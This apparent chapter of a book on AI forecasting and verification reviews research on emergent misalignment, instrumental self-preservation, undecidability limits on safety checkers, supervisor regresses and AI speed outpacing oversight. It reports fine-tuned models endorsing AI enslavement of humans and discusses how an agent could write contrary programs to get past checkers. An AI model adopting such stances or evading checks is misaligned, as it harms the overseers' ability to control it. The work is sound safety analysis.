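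Another commenter there gives a better counterexample, a thermostat set to 20°C. Its owner can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will switch on, which depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. A thermostat has almost no intelligence. The outcome is predictable because the device keeps correcting towards a fixed target and is powerful enough to reach it. More intelligence helps an agent overcome a wider range of obstacles, but the forecaster still has to know the target.

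Predicting an outcome from an agent's skill requires knowing the agent's goal. If Kasparov had secretly agreed to lose, his skill would make his defeat more certain, and a forecaster who relied on his rating would confidently predict the wrong winner. The goal must also stay fixed. A driver who forgets about the flight halfway to the airport and stops for lunch may not get there, however well he plans.

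The rules of chess define the goal, but the research agent's goal is less obvious. If its goal is to make training cheaper, the company can reasonably expect cheaper training. If its goal is to score well on the company's test of training costs, the company should expect a high score, perhaps with no real saving. Greater intelligence would make each forecast more certain but would not help the company determine which one applies.

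### Can people predict what a trained model will pursue?

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave three grounds for predicting what a superintelligence will pursue. Its designers may have given it the goal they intended. If they made it by copying a human brain, it may have inherited that person's motives. And even if its final goal is unknown, it will probably pursue things that help with almost any goal, such as continued existence and more resources. These are called instrumental goals because they are means to something else. Experiments on large language models, which did not exist when Bostrom wrote the paper, now offer some evidence about each of these grounds.

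**The designers' intentions.** In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. The fine-tuned model produced insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests. The researchers then asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for agreement with human values, and the researchers counted scores below 30 as misaligned. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original never did. Some answers said that AIs should enslave humans, and others praised Nazi ideology.

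Models trained in a similar way on secure code did not show this effect. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the intention a model infers behind the training answers matters more than their content. The effect was also stronger in more capable models, reaching about 50% in GPT-4.1 and nearly disappearing in weaker ones. A developer who tested this training only on a small model would probably have missed the effect.

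Experts do not seem to have foreseen any of this. The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* states that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody had predicted behaviour of this type. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that his team also ran a small survey asking people to predict the result without telling them it was surprising, and that the respondents did not expect it. The survey was too small to measure how badly experts forecast, but asking people before they knew the result reduces hindsight bias.

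Later work has made the size and meaning of the effect less certain. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in this field, reports that 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) counted as misaligned after fine-tuning on harmless data about aesthetic preferences, and 47 of 1,039 (4.5%) after fine-tuning on data about scatological preferences. Earlier work with deliberately misaligned code had found 4.0%, so a rate of a few per cent may be a side effect of fine-tuning on almost anything. Such a side effect does not explain the 20% rate in GPT-4o, because the same tests detected no similar effect from secure code.

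*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to erase the misbehaviour almost at once, but largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, further training could again push the models back and forth between good and bad behaviour. A forecaster would therefore have to know details of the data that seem irrelevant. Even a correct forecast of the overall rate of misbehaviour could mislead, because *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that models with similar rates can differ markedly in which behaviours have changed.

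Researchers have started trying to forecast such effects from the training data. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) has a language model rate a dataset on features that earlier experiments linked to broad misbehaviour, such as whether the data teach a consistent bad character or only isolated errors, and whether the bad behaviour looks intentional or incompetent.

These experiments only partly support Bostrom's first ground. Someone who knew the designers' intention could have predicted the trained skill, but not the large change in the models' other behaviour. However, Betley and colleagues deliberately chose harmful training data, so their results do not show how often well-meant training goes wrong.

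**Inheritance from human minds.** No AI system in use is a copy of a human brain, but language models learn from human writing, and this much looser inheritance does seem to affect their behaviour. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on nearly 15,000 number sequences from a model instructed to be evil. The training data left out those instructions but often included numbers such as 666 and 911. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, most often when the questions resembled the training data in format. One likely explanation is that GPT-4o had already learned what these numbers mean to people.

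But human writing contains villains as well as kind people, and a model trained on it could resemble either. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested whether changing the text used in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, could make models safer. Models trained on extra text about well-behaved AI, or on filtered text, misbehaved least at first. However, all four models compared became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets. What a model learns in pretraining therefore helps predict how it will behave at first, but is a poor guide to how it will behave after further training.

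**Shared instrumental goals.** Arbital gives the example of people finding a huge alien machine with superconducting cables. They could guess that the cables carry power efficiently without knowing what the power is for. Similarly, a company might expect the research agent to seek more computing time whether the agent wants cheaper training or a high test score. Unlike the other two grounds, this one does not require the forecaster to know the final goal. Bostrom thought this ground would become more useful as agents became more intelligent, because they would better recognise which means served their ends.

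This kind of prediction requires the agent to have some stable goal, however. Betley and colleagues describe the misbehaviour they found as diffuse and not directed at a goal. A model that gives one user dangerous advice and tells another that AIs should rule is not obviously working towards anything, so a list of useful means is little help in predicting what it will do next. How widely this kind of prediction applies depends on whether capable models pursue aims consistently when they misbehave.

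### Are the failures of capable models systematic or erratic?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, put this question in measurable form. They ran each model on the same question many times, usually at least 30, and divided its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers vary around that average. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance error-incoherence. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and close to 1 if its mistakes are nearly all inconsistent.

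Suppose two research agents write code to pass a set of tests, and each fails 10% of them on average. The first agent always fails the same tenth of the tests. Its results have no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0. The second has a 10% chance of failing each test. Counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, its average result on each test is 0.9, so the squared bias is 0.1² = 0.01 and the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Its error-incoherence is 0.09/(0.01 + 0.09) = 0.9. The company can learn exactly which tests the first agent will fail, but it can predict only how often the second will fail.

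Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about the behaviour of advanced AI. Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to take longer, which could explain the pattern by itself, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate but substantially more incoherent.

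Model size had a less regular effect. Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion weights, the larger ones failed more consistently on easy questions and less consistently on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned where to go before they could reliably follow a long path there.

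The researchers conclude that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, the failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The finding about length is the best supported, because the comparison within questions holds difficulty fixed. The finding about size is weaker, partly because error-incoherence can rise automatically as an agent improves. If an agent has the same chance of passing every test, its error-incoherence equals its pass rate, as with the second research agent. The models also date from 2025 and are far less capable than the leading ones of December 2026.

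A more serious limit is that these tasks had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe that their models' training had not rewarded the wrong thing in any important way. Where training does reward the wrong thing, they worry that the resulting error would dominate as models become more capable and their other errors shrink. For example, a research agent that had learned to maximise the test score might behave very consistently, and the company could predict the outcome if it knew that this was the agent's goal.

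Varied behaviour can also hide a constant aim. A driver may take a different route to the airport each week and always arrive. The researchers measured how much the text of answers to open-ended questions varied, and Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time to a question about being disconnected. This counts somewhat against a fixed drive for self-preservation, which would be expected in an agent with lasting aims if the argument from instrumental goals is right. But the different answers could still serve one aim, as the driver's routes do. To find out, an experimenter would have to let the agent act and compare the results of the different actions it takes.

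Averaging several attempts reduces erratic errors. Averaging nine independent attempts at each test would reduce the second research agent's variance from 0.09 to 0.01 and its error-incoherence from 0.9 to 0.5. Hägele and colleagues confirmed with o4-mini that variance is inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, up to the 32 they tried, while bias does not change. Averaging works for answers to questions, but not for actions that can't be undone, such as deleting a colleague's data.

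### Is prediction a more basic problem than alignment?

Alignment means building AI systems whose aims match those of people. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that prediction is the more basic problem. Let *T* be the set of acceptable outcomes, for example all those in which humanity survives. To know that a system is aligned, people must know that it will tend to bring about outcomes in *T*, which is a prediction. So nobody can confirm a solution to alignment without some solution to the prediction problem.

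The obvious reply is that knowing the goal is enough, as it is with a strong chess program. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that safety does not require predicting every action, but ask how anyone could know the goal of an advanced AI. They consider three views of what a goal is:

- If a goal is only a summary of what a system tends to do, in the sense that rabbits want carrots because they tend to eat them, then using the goal to predict behaviour is circular.
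- If a goal is something that a system learns in training, its makers may be wrong about what it has learned. A robot that has learned to find the red square in a maze might, once it gets hold of red paint, start painting the ground red.
- If engineers could write the goal directly into the system, they would know it. But nobody knows how to do this for the kinds of system most likely to reach general intelligence.

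The robot example is the strongest part of the case, and the experiments with insecure code show that such surprises do occur. The charge of circularity is weaker, because inferring a goal from past behaviour and using it to predict new behaviour is ordinary induction. Chess ratings work the same way. These predictions can fail under distribution shift, but that does not make the reasoning circular.

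Even if the argument is right about what people would have to know, it does not show that they should work on prediction first. Engineers can also make a system easier to predict, for instance by giving it fewer options, and some bounds hold whatever the system's goals are. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are dubious, because the behaviour of smarter systems lies beyond an "epistemic event horizon". Yet they say that their argument gives reason to think such a catastrophe more likely, which is itself a vague forecast about those systems.

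In a 1998 exchange about Vinge's singularity, Bostrom and the physicist Michael Nielsen were more optimistic that much would remain predictable. Bostrom predicted, for example, that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also thought that its creators could influence its values, which would let people forecast more. The prediction about space relies on instrumental goals, since space contains resources useful for nearly any purpose. It may well be right, but it would not help people decide whether to build the system, because a superintelligence could colonise space whether humanity thrived or went extinct. Forecasts based on the system's values require control over those values, which Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt anyone has.

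### What physics rules out for any agent

We can predict some things about a superintelligence without knowing its goals, because physics limits what any agent can do. Conservation of energy applies to every machine, for example. A less obvious limit comes from chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that no forecaster, however intelligent, can reliably predict the details of such systems far ahead.

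An analysis published by the research group AI Impacts (Heninger, 2023) considers a ball bouncing between the round disks of a pinball machine. Two balls that start on slightly different paths hit a disk at slightly different points, leave at different angles and drift further apart before the next bounce. According to the analysis, the uncertainty in the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, which turns an uncertainty the size of an atom into one the size of a disk. Since no one can locate the ball more precisely than an atom's width, no one can predict its path beyond that point. A measurement a million times finer would extend the prediction by fewer than nine bounces.

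*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) shows the same effect with the rule *xₜ* = *xₜ₋₁*² − 1.9. Starting from 0.5, an initial error of one ten-billionth ruins the forecast after 49 steps. Measuring the starting value a million times more accurately extends the forecast to only 74 steps, about 1.5 times as far. It is still easy to predict that the value will always stay between −2 and 2, and better measurement hardly improves that prediction.

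Heninger and Johnson note that forecasters can often predict the statistics of simple chaotic motion, such as how often each result occurs, even when they can't predict the next result. In messier systems the statistics can also change unpredictably, so these forecasts fail too. The human brain may be partly chaotic, though no one knows how much this affects behaviour. If the effect is large, it would limit how precisely an AI could manipulate a person over a long period. It would also make it harder to copy a human mind into a computer, and so to use the kind of inheritance Bostrom described.

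These limits constrain forecasting more than action, because an agent that can keep observing and adjusting depends less on a detailed forecast. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* points out that an expert pinball player keeps the ball within reach of the flippers and repeatedly corrects its course, rather than calculating its whole path. The driver who can't foresee the traffic likewise reaches the airport by reacting to it. Chaos does rule out plans that need a detailed long-range forecast, such as setting off a distant event with one precisely chosen nudge.

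Another commenter concludes that an agent steering a chaotic system has to keep intervening, so it loses control if it loses its connection. For example, a company worried about an agent's influence on a financial market could cut off the agent's trading access. The agent could then no longer steer the market, though its earlier trades might still have large effects that neither the company nor the agent could foresee.

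## What undecidability theorems show about checking AI systems

Mathematicians have proved that no general method can answer certain questions about computer programs, even with all of a program's code and unlimited time. Several writers conclude from this that nobody will ever be able to verify that an advanced AI system is safe.

These questions are undecidable, which means that no single algorithm answers them correctly in every case. The best known is the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop on a given input or run for ever. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for all programs. If one could, anyone could write a contrary program that contains a copy of this predictor, runs it on the contrary program's own code, and does the opposite of what it predicts, so that the prediction is always wrong. Rummens and Cuypers' contrary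 program has to read the prediction first, but this one calculates the prediction itself.

Rice's theorem (1953) extends the result to almost any yes-or-no question about what programs do. If some programs have a certain behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly tell, for every program, whether it has that behaviour. Examples from *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) are whether a program ever outputs the letter X and whether an agent ever acts outside its permitted set of actions. The theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it has more than 100 lines.

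### A program that does harm when another program stops

Suppose the research agent writes programs, and the company wants a checker that reads each one and decides whether it will ever delete a colleague's data. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, used the halting problem to argue that no perfect checker for harm can exist. Applied to the research agent, the proof runs as follows:

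1. Suppose there is a checker that always finishes and is right about every program.
2. Take any program *M* and any input *w*. Nobody knows whether *M* stops on *w*.
3. Write a new program that runs *M* on *w* in a sealed simulation, where nothing *M* does can affect real data. If the simulation ends, the new program deletes the colleague's data.
4. If *M* stops, the new program does harm. If *M* runs for ever, the new program never reaches the instruction to delete.
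5. Give the new program's code to the checker. Its verdict of "harmful" or "safe" also settles whether *M* stops.
6. Since *M* and *w* could be anything, the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So there is no such checker.

The proof assumes that programs may use unlimited time and memory, that harm is a definite event, and that the checker must give a correct verdict on every program. It does not assume that the harmful program is intelligent. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives a short example based on Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The program tests 4, 6, 8 and so on, and performs a forbidden action if it finds an exception, so it is safe if and only if the conjecture is true. Nobody has found an exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, but that does not prove the program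 safe.

Alfonseca and colleagues went further and concluded that strict containment of a superintelligence is infeasible. They assumed that the superintelligence would include every program a universal computer can run, that its input could be as complex as the state of the world, and that containing it would require simulating it. Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which is also pessimistic about control, notes that their proof works "only for arbitrary programs". The proof also does not apply to containment that does not depend on judging the program, such as keeping the research agent's machines disconnected from the outside.

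### Processes that can be known only by running them

A related idea is computational irreducibility. A process is computationally irreducible if the fastest way to learn its state after a million steps is to work through all million steps. Even a process that always reaches an answer can be irreducible. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) argues from the halting problem and Gödel's incompleteness theorems that the behaviour of any sufficiently expressive AI will be irreducible and therefore unpredictable.

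That conclusion depends on how much detail the forecaster wants. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, studied cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, each cell takes a new value based on its own value and those of its two neighbours. There are eight possible patterns of three cells, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks and threw away some of the detail. For 240 of the 256 automata, they found a rule that the blocks followed exactly.

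Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld gave each block of three cells the value 1 if all three cells were 1, and 0 otherwise. The blocks then follow rule 128, under which a block is 1 at the next step only if it and both its neighbours are 1 now. A run of five blocks with value 1 therefore shrinks to three, then to one, then to nothing. Anyone can predict how the blocks will change without working out the individual cells.

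However, nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible. Rule 110, which can carry out any computation, is the only one of the 256 rules with such a proof. Its predictable coarse version is trivial, since it records only that the pattern 01010 can appear in the starting row and never again. This is of little interest as physics, but it has the form of a bound, because it rules out an event in a system that can compute anything. If 01010 stood for harm, this bound would be all that a safety engineer needed. Engineers cannot count on harm matching a pattern that can be ruled out this way, and for many other patterns, whether they will ever appear is undecidable.

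Designers can make part of a system predictable. Israeli and Goldenfeld describe a combined automaton in which each cell holds a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows rule 128. The whole automaton is irreducible, but the digits alone are easy to predict because the letters never affect them. A timer that cuts the research agent's power on Friday is predictable for the same reason, provided that nothing the agent does can affect the timer.

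### Systems that always stop

Melo and colleagues accept that no procedure can check every possible AI system, and propose building only systems that always stop. They assume that a judge already exists, meaning a program that takes an input and an output and returns true if the output is acceptable. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of arithmetic and then stops. If its input is *L* bits long, a checker can run it on all 2^*L* inputs and apply the judge to each output. Whether every output is acceptable is therefore decidable, but the check is impractical even for 100-bit inputs, which have about 10³⁰ possible values.

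Melo and colleagues therefore recommend running the judge during use. Whenever the judge rejects an output, the system replaces it with a harmless one that the judge accepts. This guarantees acceptable outputs without predicting what the network will produce, and it works for any network that stops. They admit that the difficulty is then in writing the judge.

Agents complicate the plan because they run a network in a loop, reading the results of each action and deciding what to do next. Even if every pass through the network stops, the loop may not. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that ends the loop after a fixed number of passes. They also suggest an objective of the form

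*U*(*t*, *s*) = *R*(*s*) − *C*(*t*),

where *R* is the reward for reaching state *s*, and *C* is a cost that grows with running time *t* until it exceeds every possible reward. This would give the research agent a reason to stop, but it guarantees stopping only if the agent really pursues *U*, and training does not reliably produce the intended goal. The counter does not depend on the agent's goals.

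Guaranteeing that a program stops is also not enough to make its safety decidable. Consider a program that reads a number *n*, tests Goldbach's conjecture on every even number up to *n*, deletes data if it finds an exception, and then stops. It stops on every input, but it is safe on every input only if the conjecture is true. To make the question decidable, the company must also limit the size of the inputs. Melo and colleagues limit input size in their worked case, but not in their broader statement that guaranteed halting makes other properties decidable. They are clear that a system whose safety is decidable may still be unsafe, since a system that always stops can be harmful every time it runs.

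### Self-modification and the regress of supervisors

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that verification remains a problem even for finite systems. The paper accepts that exhaustive search can always settle whether one fixed finite system is safe. But this may be infeasible, because the problem is PSPACE-hard for some safety requirements. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate (polynomial) amount of memory, and no known method solves all of those quickly.

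The reply adds that no algorithm can verify a requirement for all finite systems at once. This rests on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list every statement of first-order logic that holds in all finite structures. First-order logic is a standard formal language for describing objects and their relations. The proof again uses the halting problem. A first-order statement can describe a complete run of a program, and that statement holds in some finite structure exactly when the program stops.

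The company, however, wants to verify one agent on one cluster. Gumbau Mezquita answers that an agent that modifies itself could turn into any of the other systems, but that is true only if nothing limits its size. On a cluster with a fixed amount of memory, the agent can turn only into the finitely many versions that fit. Searching them all would take far too much computation, but the problem is still decidable. If the agent can obtain more hardware, nobody knows the limit in advance, and Trakhtenbrot's theorem becomes more relevant.

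Gumbau Mezquita also proves a theorem about self-modification itself. Let Φ be a procedure that turns any program *x* into its next version, Φ(*x*). No algorithm can decide, for every *x*, whether *x* and Φ(*x*) are either both safe or both unsafe. The theorem assumes that:

- Φ always finishes, and the behaviour of the new version depends only on the behaviour of the old one, not on how its code is written;
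- a program that never produces any output counts as unsafe, and Φ does not turn it into a safe one;
- Φ makes at least one safe program unsafe.

The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same safety status. The assumption about silent programs excludes simple prohibitions, such as never deleting data, because a program that does nothing satisfies them. This exclusion matters little, because Rice's theorem requires only that some programs keep their status under Φ and others do not. The assumption about how the code is written is a more serious restriction, because a real agent edits code, and the edits may differ between two programs that behave alike today.

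This theorem does not support Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion that no algorithm can tell whether a system already known to be safe will remain safe after its next change. In the article's own example, a program is safe if it gives an output for every input, and Φ produces a version that can give an output only for the input 0. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, so a checker that always predicts "unsafe" is right about all of them. However, no algorithm can determine whether a program was safe before the change.

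The conclusion does hold for some other kinds of modification. Suppose that today's version of the agent's program runs a calculation and stops if the calculation ends, and that the next version will run the same calculation and then delete data. Today's version is safe whether or not the calculation ends. The next version is safe only if the calculation never ends, and no algorithm can determine that for every calculation.

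A system with restrictions on what it may change can have a lasting certificate of safety even while its behaviour keeps changing. If the research agent can rewrite its planning code but not the filter on its commands, its behaviour can keep changing while the filter continues to block every command that deletes data. Gumbau Mezquita's inference that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have such a certificate is therefore too strong for restricted systems. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting Φ can avoid the theorem, though it limits self-improvement, and that a self-modifying system need not be unsafe. Another remedy is to stop the agent after each change and check the new version before it runs, so that no version runs unchecked.

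The company might instead use a second AI system to supervise the first. Gumbau Mezquita argues that this leads to an endless regress. A supervisor that can inspect only part of the agent's behaviour will miss violations in the rest. A supervisor that can represent all of it must be as general as the agent, so it needs a supervisor too, and the top level remains unchecked however many levels the company adds.

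This argument assumes that every supervisor also modifies itself in ways that can make it unsafe, but a supervisor does not have to modify itself. A proof checker, for example, is a small program that never changes. It can confirm that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones, even if it could never have found the proof. The agent could submit every program with a proof that the program is safe, a method called proof-carrying code. Checking the proof is much easier than working out what an arbitrary program does. Someone still has to trust the checker, but it is short and fixed, so a few people can read it.

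*Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (Yampolskiy, 2016) gives an earlier and less formal version of the regress. Any verifier may contain errors and so needs another verifier, so people can grow more confident but never certain. The same is true of mathematical proofs and ordinary software, and Yampolskiy cites an estimate that at least a third of mathematical publications contain errors. The regress is a good reason not to claim certainty, but it does not show that AI systems are harder to verify than theorems, which mathematicians rely on all the time.

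### What a rulebook can certify

Pérez-Acle considers a gatekeeper that must decide from a program's code whether to let it run. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for permitted programs and another for forbidden ones, and every verdict needs evidence that a machine can check in finite time. The programs can perform any computation without limits on time or memory, and the rules concern only their visible behaviour. Under these assumptions, what finite evidence can establish depends on the rule:

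| Rule | Can finite evidence expose every violation? | Can finite evidence clear every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secrets the program receives | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

Running a program until it takes the forbidden action is enough to detect a violation. It is not enough to identify all the safe programs, because a program that has behaved well so far might take the forbidden action at its next step. For secrecy, running the program may not reveal even a violation. The violation may consist of one copy of the report continuing after the other has ended, and an observer cannot distinguish a report that has ended from one that is slow. The theorem is that no rulebook of this kind clears all the safe programs without also clearing an unsafe one. Some programs can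 still be cleared, and anyone can check, for example, that a program with no instruction that can delete data is safe.

Every rulebook that makes no mistakes therefore leaves out some safe programs, and Pérez-Acle shows how to write such a program. It searches for evidence that the rulebook certifies it, and performs the forbidden action if it finds any. A rulebook that makes no mistakes cannot certify this program, so the program never finds any evidence and is safe. The program is longer than the code that checks the rulebook's evidence by a roughly constant amount. In tests with four certifiers of 64 to 409 characters, the extra code was 938 to 949 characters long.

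If every program must end within *T* steps, the gatekeeper can check a program by running it in isolation for *T* steps and watching what it does. But no gatekeeper that is always right can be much faster than this on every program, because a contrary program can run the gatekeeper on its own code and do the opposite of the verdict. In one experiment the limit was 1,024 steps, and a gatekeeper gave its verdict after simulating 512. The contrary program written against it still had time to do the opposite, at step 515. A gatekeeper that used the whole limit was right, because the program had no steps left after the verdict. Lewis and Richardson made the same point about people: the result depends on who finishes calculating first.

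Limited memory also makes every question about a program's behaviour decidable in principle. A program with *m* bits of memory has at most 2^*m* possible states, so after 2^*m* steps it must have returned to an earlier state and started repeating itself. If it has done no harm by then, it will never do any. With 100 bits, that is already about 10³⁰ steps, and the research agent has billions of times more memory.

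Contrary programs are rare unless someone writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions and found that 1.6% of those it could classify were unsafe. An 8-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions. Tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length. These toy programs are nothing like a language model, so the percentages do not carry over, but they show that we can infer little from a worst-case theorem about how often a simple check fails.

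The gatekeeper can also settle for less than a verdict on every program. Let *O* be the programs that the company needs to run and *P* all the programs that are safe. The gatekeeper needs only a checkable set *A* that contains all of *O* and nothing outside *P*:

*O* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *P*.

The verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of an operating system, admits only programs that it can prove safe and rejects the others, including some that are harmless. Such caution can exclude many safe programs. Among very simple machines, the crudest safe list admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states and only 47.3% of those with five. Better lists would admit more, but they may still reject the programs that a company with a hard task most needs.

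### Checking one fixed network

Questions about a single trained network are decidable if its input and the precision of its numbers are limited, but answering them can take a lot of computation. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied networks made of ReLUs, units that pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into 0. With *n* such units, a checker may have to consider 2^*n* combinations of positive and negative. Verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

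Katz and colleagues nevertheless proved several properties of 45 networks that an aircraft collision-avoidance system might use. They proved, for instance, that the system will always report no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away. Each network had 300 ReLUs, each either active or inactive, so in theory there were 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations to consider. Their program could ignore many of the ReLUs during the search, so checking these networks was easier than the worst case.

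Language models mostly use a different design, the transformer, in which the network compares each piece of text with others. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) analysed a simplified type in which each position attends to exactly one other position. They studied how hard it is to decide whether such a network accepts at least one input. Many safety questions have this form, such as whether any text would make a monitor approve a forbidden command. The problem is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning that in the worst case a checker needs memory that grows exponentially with the size of the network's description. Deciding whether two networks accept the same inputs is just as hard.

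The hard cases are networks built to count to enormous numbers. Such a network can be fairly small and still accept only inputs of at least 2^(2^*n*) symbols, where the network's size grows only moderately with *n*. For *n* = 6 this is about 18 quintillion symbols, far more than any language model can read at once. Limiting input length excludes these cases but does not make exhaustive checking possible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 pieces of text allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different inputs of 1,000 pieces. Bergsträßer and colleagues propose looking for types of transformer that cannot count so high and would be easier to verify. They also report that practical tools for transformers lag far behind those for simpler networks.

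Without such limits, undecidability returns. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, proved that idealised transformers that write out intermediate steps can carry out any computation. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) notes that almost all questions of formal reasoning are undecidable for transformers that both read and generate text. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) finds that satisfiability is also undecidable in the general case for state space models, a rival design, so changing the architecture does not easily avoid the problem. These results hardly matter for the research agent, because it can write any program and run it on the company's cluster.

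### Why the worst case is not the usual case

These undecidability theorems all apply even to very simple software. A perfect checker is as impossible for payroll programs as for superintelligent agents, and the Goldbach program is only a few lines long. The proofs do not become stronger as a system becomes more intelligent. If undecidability alone made AI impossible to verify, it would make all software impossible to verify, yet engineers do prove facts about particular programs, usually by writing the program so that a proof is possible. Großmann (2026) relies on several of these theorems in a pessimistic account, *AI Alignment is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, but grants that they concern the worst case and do not make every restricted system hard to verify.

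The undecidability theorems don't settle whether a particular trained network has a manageable proof of a particular property. The network may be a hard case, since training selects weights for performance rather than to make the network's properties easy to prove.

Intelligence does matter indirectly. Random programs are rarely contrary, but a capable agent that wanted to get past a checker could write contrary programs deliberately if it knew the checker's code. This would gain it little against a checker that rejects whatever it cannot prove safe, because that checker would reject the contrary programs along with some harmless ones. The danger is a checker that must rule on every program by a deadline, or that approves a program because it has found nothing wrong. A company under pressure to keep its agent productive could easily end up using one of these.

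The theorems show that no checker can accept every safe program, reject every unsafe one and always finish, unless the programs' time, memory or form is limited. Even with such limits, a checker may be far too slow. Watching a system for a finite time also cannot prove that it will never do something, unless the watcher knows something about its structure, such as that its machines have no outside connection. A company that wants a guarantee has to restrict what the agent may run or change, which will also exclude some safe and useful programs. The theorems do not determine how valuable those programs are, but if they are very valuable, competitors will be tempted to drop the restriction, as Vinge expected.

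## Systems that act faster than people can follow

A correct check is no help if its answer comes after the harm, as Wiener feared it would. How likely that is depends on the machine's speed, a word that covers three different things:

- Reaction time is the delay between an event and the system's response to it.
- Rate of thought is how quickly the system gets through one chain of reasoning, in which each step needs the result of the step before.
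- Total output is how much work all the copies of the system do between them in a given time.

A system can be fast in one of these ways and slow in another. A small program on the company's cluster can respond to a failing disk within a millisecond, without reasoning. The research agent may need ten minutes to work out why a training run failed. A thousand copies of the agent could investigate a thousand failed runs in that time, but each investigation would still take ten minutes.

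### From transistors to thoughts

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, uses the speed of computer hardware to argue that people underestimate how fast AI could be. Transistors, the switches in a computer chip, can fire roughly a billion times a second, about ten million times faster than brain cells, which fire roughly 100 times a second. Critch shows people a slow-motion film in which a crowd barely moves, and asks them to imagine AI systems all over the world deciding and acting ten million times faster than humans. For those systems, each second would be like 116 days of working time, and each year like ten million years. People would seem to them almost as still as plants, and the systems might give them about as much consideration. Critch prefers this exercise to describing one particular catastrophe, because listeners usually think of a way to avoid that catastrophe and then stop worrying.

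The ratio is about right for the components, but a thought takes many switches of a transistor. Only the switches that must happen one after another limit the speed, since a chip can do the rest in parallel. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on Yudkowsky and Soares's website If Anyone Builds It, has a more cautious version of the argument. It supposes that the work of one nerve impulse takes 1,000 transistor operations in sequence. Dividing a billion operations a second by 1,000 and then by 100 gives a machine that thinks 10,000 times faster than a person. This is meant to illustrate what physics allows, and it leaves out the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. Some critics think 1,000 is far too low. But even with 100,000 operations in sequence the ratio would be 100, and a mind that did 100 days' thinking in a day would still be hard to supervise.

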